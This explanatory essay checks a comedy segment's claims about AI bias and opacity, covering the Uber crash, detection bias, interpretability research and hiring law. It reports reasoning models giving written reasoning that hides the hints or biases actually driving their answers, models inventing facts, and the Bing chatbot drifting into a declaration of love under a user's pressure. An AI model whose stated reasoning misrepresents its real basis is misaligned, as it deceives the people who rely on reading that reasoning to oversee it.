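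The claim about self-driving cars comes from different research, probably *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern. They had people label the skin tone of pedestrians in a large public collection of American street scenes, then tested standard detection models on it. The models were about five percentage points less accurate on average for pedestrians with darker skin. Neither time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap.

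Lighter-skinned pedestrians were more than three times as common in the data, so they had more influence on the average error, which training reduces. At a ratio of three to one, lowering the error rate by one point for the larger group reduces that average as much as lowering it by three points for the smaller group. Wilson and colleagues found that giving errors on the smaller group more weight during training could reduce the gap. However, they tested research models on still images, not the software in any company's cars, which also use other sensors such as radar.

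In a larger test in 2023, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a detection gap of 7.5 percentage points between people with lighter and darker skin. The paper was later renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and its summary no longer mentions a skin-tone gap. The finding that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults held up. Oliver's claim has some support, but the evidence that children are at a disadvantage is stronger.

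Researchers can find a gap of this sort without understanding how the network works. Counting the people from each group in the training data shows, before training starts, whether a group is underrepresented. An outcome audit afterwards shows whether the model performs worse for that group. Both checks require someone to label the groups first, and collections of street scenes do not usually record skin tone.

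### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had detected, first by radar and then mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

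| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

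The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. If it braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would need

19.7² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. The first detection came four times as early as that.

The system wasted the time because of how Uber's engineers had designed it. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

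The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake unnecessarily. By the end of the delay it was too late to avoid the collision, and in that situation the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

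The NTSB named the human operator as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at her phone. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Oliver mentioned the missing provision for jaywalkers "among other issues" but didn't name the others, which weaken the case as an example of a black box.

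The investigators learned most of this from the car's recorded data and from Uber's descriptions of its own design. People had written the rule about discarded positions, the one-second delay and the assumption about crosswalks, and any engineer at the company could have read them. The report doesn't explain why the classification kept changing, and opacity may have mattered here. Even so, classifiers often switch between labels for an unusual object, and a safer design would have kept tracking anything moving towards the car, whatever its label. Uber changed these rules after the crash. It told the NTSB that in a simulation with the original sensor data, the new software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

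### Were these failures foreseeable?

A defender of Oliver could reply that every fault looks simple once someone has found it. Oliver claimed that AI is stupid in ways people can't always predict, and explaining a fault afterwards doesn't refute that.

The reply that these failures were hard to foresee is weakest for the Uber crash. People often cross roads outside crosswalks, and an engineer listing the hazards of a city street would think of that early. Anyone who had counted the faces from each group in the data could also have foreseen the gap in facial analysis.

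The argument that opacity hid the problem is much stronger for the ruler. An image contains an enormous number of details, and a researcher would have to suspect the scale bar before testing its effect. The cues in the knee X-rays were even harder to find, because they were differences between machines and clinics that a radiologist might never notice. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) say the black-box nature of deep learning makes such results easy to misinterpret. With a readable list of everything the models relied on, the researchers would not have needed an absurd question about beans to expose the problem.

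Developers can still catch a false cue that nobody has thought of by testing the program on images from somewhere else. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), networks that had learned from one collection of skin images did worse on another. According to *CAMEO*, balanced tests on familiar data can miss false cues, which then appear as gaps in performance between clinics, devices and skin tones. Testing on outside images works only if those images lack the cue, and a second hospital may have the same habits as the first. A drop in accuracy is reason enough to keep a program away from patients, but it doesn't identify the cue, which someone has to find before the program can be repaired.

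## Whether explanations can be had and what they would fix

Investigators eventually worked out why the skin-cancer program associated rulers with cancer and why the Uber car failed to stop. When Oliver's segment aired, nobody had similarly explained the Bing chatbot's declaration of love or the biography of a nonexistent Belgian chemist.

### Two unexplained outputs

In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admitted to testing the chatbot's limits during their two-hour conversation. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, and encouraged it to be "as unfiltered as possible". After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he tried to change the subject, it kept returning to its love for him.

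Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why this had happened, though the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, said that in chats of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person asking. Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*.

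Oliver was right that Microsoft couldn't explain the declaration, but he left out the general explanation the company did give. A five-turn limit prevents the kind of hour-long conversation that led up to the declaration, so Microsoft could make a repeat less likely without knowing the exact cause. The limit also cut off harmless long conversations, and a better understanding of the fault might have let Microsoft avoid that.

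The biography comes from *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (Johnson and Iziev, 2022). Steven Johnson asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, for an essay about "Antoine De Machelet". The essay gave him a date of birth (2 October 1798), a birthplace (Ghent) and work on the conservation of energy. GPT-3 had learned to continue text with likely words, and a biography of a chemist is likely to contain such details whether or not the chemist existed. This explains the details in general but not why GPT-3 produced Ghent in particular, which readers don't need to know to distrust the biography.

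### Explaining a model from outside

Many researchers try to explain a trained model by studying how its answers depend on its inputs. For images, the usual result is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. One method is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the model again and record how the answer changes. If covering a patch of an X-ray lowers the estimated chance of pneumonia from 80% to 50%, the patch scores 30 points. Other methods calculate how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

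DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, argues that such audits could help regulators assess a product, doctors decide whether to trust it and developers design better tests. Heat maps, combined with comparisons between groups of patients, revealed a fault in a pneumonia program, which was using the left and right labels on X-rays to identify the hospital a patient had attended.

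However, a heat map shows where a program gets its information, but not what that information is. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the program relies on the mole's colour, its border or its texture. A map can also miss a cue. Suppose an X-ray has two labels and either is enough to identify the hospital. Covering either one alone doesn't change the program's output, so the method described above gives each a score of zero, even though the program depends on them.

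Some explanation methods fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, and some of the heat maps barely changed. Such maps are therefore little help in understanding what the network learned from its training.

Developers also tend to check too few images. DeGrave found that groups who built programs to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had each published only one to three heat maps. DeGrave's own audit found that such programs relied on differences between image sources instead of signs of disease. The audit also used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what would have to change for the program to give a different answer. The experiments that added scale bars to photographs of moles were a simple version of this.

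### Using models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining black boxes is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

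Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues used data from Florida to produce a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
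- has more than three previous offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check these rules by hand and point out if the court has miscounted the offences. The rules also clearly show that the model treats young men more harshly than young women, which people can argue about.

Readable rules can still be unfair, though. Anyone could read the invented firm's screening model and still miss the bias in its preference for the word "executed".

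Rudin's claim that simple models are just as accurate is most convincing when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. Images are harder. DeGrave describes a breast-screening system from 1998 that looked for two patterns chosen by its programmers, clusters of bright spots and lines radiating from a point. Developers have since turned to networks that find their own patterns. A possible compromise is to have a network estimate features a doctor would recognise, such as whether a mole is asymmetrical, and combine them with a simple formula. DeGrave had not seen such a model in clinical use. Nobody has a short list of rules that could replace the large language model behind a chatbot.

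### Reading the internal workings of a chatbot

Interpretability researchers therefore try to understand the large models that already exist. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model that Anthropic was then selling. They built a copy that is easier to interpret, which approximates some of the model's calculations with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected each other and tested their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

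One of their results explains how a model can come to invent facts:

1. When a user asks Claude a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes it towards an apology.
2. If the question is about an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, these features stay active. Claude says it can't tell which sport Batkin plays.
3. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Claude answers correctly.
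4. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, also activates some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly. When the researchers asked for a paper by Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy had not written.

In the last case, the model had recognised the name without having the answer. The researchers reproduced this fault by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess. Claude eventually declined to answer the question about Karpathy when they strongly suppressed those features.

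This is much closer to what Oliver asked for than a heat map is, but it probably isn't what happened with De Machelet. Claude's tendency to decline to answer came from later training, and it should stay active when a name is made up. GPT-3 probably had much less of this tendency to begin with. Before the later training, Claude's underlying model also made up a sport for Batkin.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some tests gave unexpected results. For instance, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

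Other researchers have found similar mechanisms. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signals that distinguish known from unknown names, and could make a model refuse questions about the former or invent facts about the latter. More recently, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word a score. The researchers compared the highest score for a word that would begin an answer with the highest for one that would begin an admission of ignorance:

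Δ = z(answer) − z(admission)

A positive Δ means the model is inclined to answer, and this matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ was zero or higher for 27% of questions that had no answer, even though the models' internal signals partly distinguished these from answerable ones. Typically, about 5% of a model's components controlled whether it answered. Those in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and those in later layers didn't reduce it enough.

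Knowing this did not provide an obvious fix. Making the components that favour an admission up to 1,000 times stronger barely reduced the number of unjustified answers. It worked better to add a small program that read the signals from these components and decided whether the model should answer. This made the decision 12.2 percentage points more accurate, and the researchers did not need to understand the whole model to do it.

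Most of these models had between 3 and 14 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the best commercial models, though the additional program also worked on models with up to 35 billion. Some researchers have scaled back the goal of fully understanding models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer entire models to working on narrower problems where it could measure progress.

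### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is another output of the black box and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Anthropic found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

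That mistake is harmless, but others are more worrying. When Anthropic gave Claude a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

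The same thing can happen in hiring. Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that models showed racial and sex bias in simulated hiring, but that their written reasoning showed no sign of it, so an employer who read the reasoning for each rejection would have found nothing wrong. Written reasoning can expose a fault when the model mentions it, but a plausible reason is weak evidence that the decision was fair.

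### What European law requires

The European rules that Oliver called a good start became the AI Act in 2024. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that supply such software must check their training data for bias, keep technical records, give employers enough information to interpret the results, and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the software and must tell applicants that they use it.

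The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The employer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This is less than Oliver's "exactly how and why", and an employer could probably provide it even if no one could follow the model's calculations.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The duties would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

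An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to information about decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said that handing over a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can find this out by running the program again with different data, even if the program is a black box.

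### Can applicants prove discrimination in the United States?

American law already prohibits the kind of discrimination Fox Cahn described. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a selection method disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Fox Cahn complained that "you just can't prove it".

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains why applicants struggle to win discrimination claims over hiring software. They need data on a large group to show a disparate impact, but see only their own results. They may not know how the software assessed them or have any reason to suspect it of bias. If they do find a gap, the employer can defend the software by showing that it accurately predicts something relevant to the job. Federal guidelines do not require the employer to understand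 why the predictions are accurate. This defence suits machine learning well because developers train models to predict accurately. The defence can work even if the model predicts performance reviews that are themselves biased. Applicants can still win if they identify another method that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity.

Even so, applicants have sometimes found evidence without seeing inside the software. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023. The case was unusually easy because a fixed age limit obviously changes the result, whereas a learned bias may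 only slightly change an applicant's chances.

The lawsuit against Workday is a better test of Fox Cahn's claim. Many large employers use the company's software to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue and accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. But a lawsuit that gets this far can force a company to hand over data that applicants could not collect themselves.

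In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact. This makes federal help less likely, but individuals can still sue.

New York City has tried to make evidence of bias available before anyone sues. Since July 2023, employers there who rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audits compare results by sex and race. The law doesn't require the tool to pass, so an employer can report a large gap and keep using the software, though a rejected applicant could cite the figures in a lawsuit.

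In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers can decide that their tools don't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders have no way to check those judgments. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

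Fox Cahn's claim is therefore too strong if it means nobody can ever prove such a case. But it fairly describes the position of most rejected applicants, who would need a long lawsuit or an unusually obvious rule to get the evidence.

### Should the law require explanations or audits?

The best argument for explanations is that people are entitled to challenge decisions about themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change to get a different result. Suppose a program rejects an applicant because it misread the dates on a résumé and inferred a five-year gap in employment. If such errors are equally common in every group, an audit will find nothing wrong, but an explanation that mentions the gap lets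 the applicant correct the error.

The best argument for audits is that a true explanation can conceal discrimination. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that they live too far from work, and only a comparison between groups would show that this rule excludes more Black applicants than White ones. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that checking a program's design in advance cannot guarantee fair results, so someone has to examine the results too. An audit also works on a model that nobody can explain.

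Audits can also miss bias. Auditors need to know applicants' race and sex, and applicants may have good reasons not to disclose other characteristics, such as disability or sexual orientation. Averages can hide problems, as they did with the pymetrics games. Brookings points out that a model could select equal shares of two groups while choosing well from one and almost at random from the other.

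For the bias Oliver described, audits should come first, because disparate impact is a difference between groups, and explaining one person's decision can't establish it. Explanations are more useful for correcting mistakes about individuals. The law can require both, and *Hidden in Code* (Rubin, 2026) recommends transparency rules and bias audits, along with a legal presumption of disparate impact.

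### Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Employers and lawmakers often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled how strongly the recommendations favoured candidates of a particular race.

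Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. Biased recommendations shifted their choices toward whichever group the system favoured. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them only somewhat less likely to choose in line with racial stereotypes.

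Professional recruiters choosing their own colleagues might have taken more care than these participants did, but they would face the same difficulty. When several candidates are equally qualified, each biased recommendation looks reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone counts the results of many decisions. Telling reviewers to overrule the software more often could lead to worse hires, since in Cowgill's experiment the program chose better engineers than the experienced screeners did.
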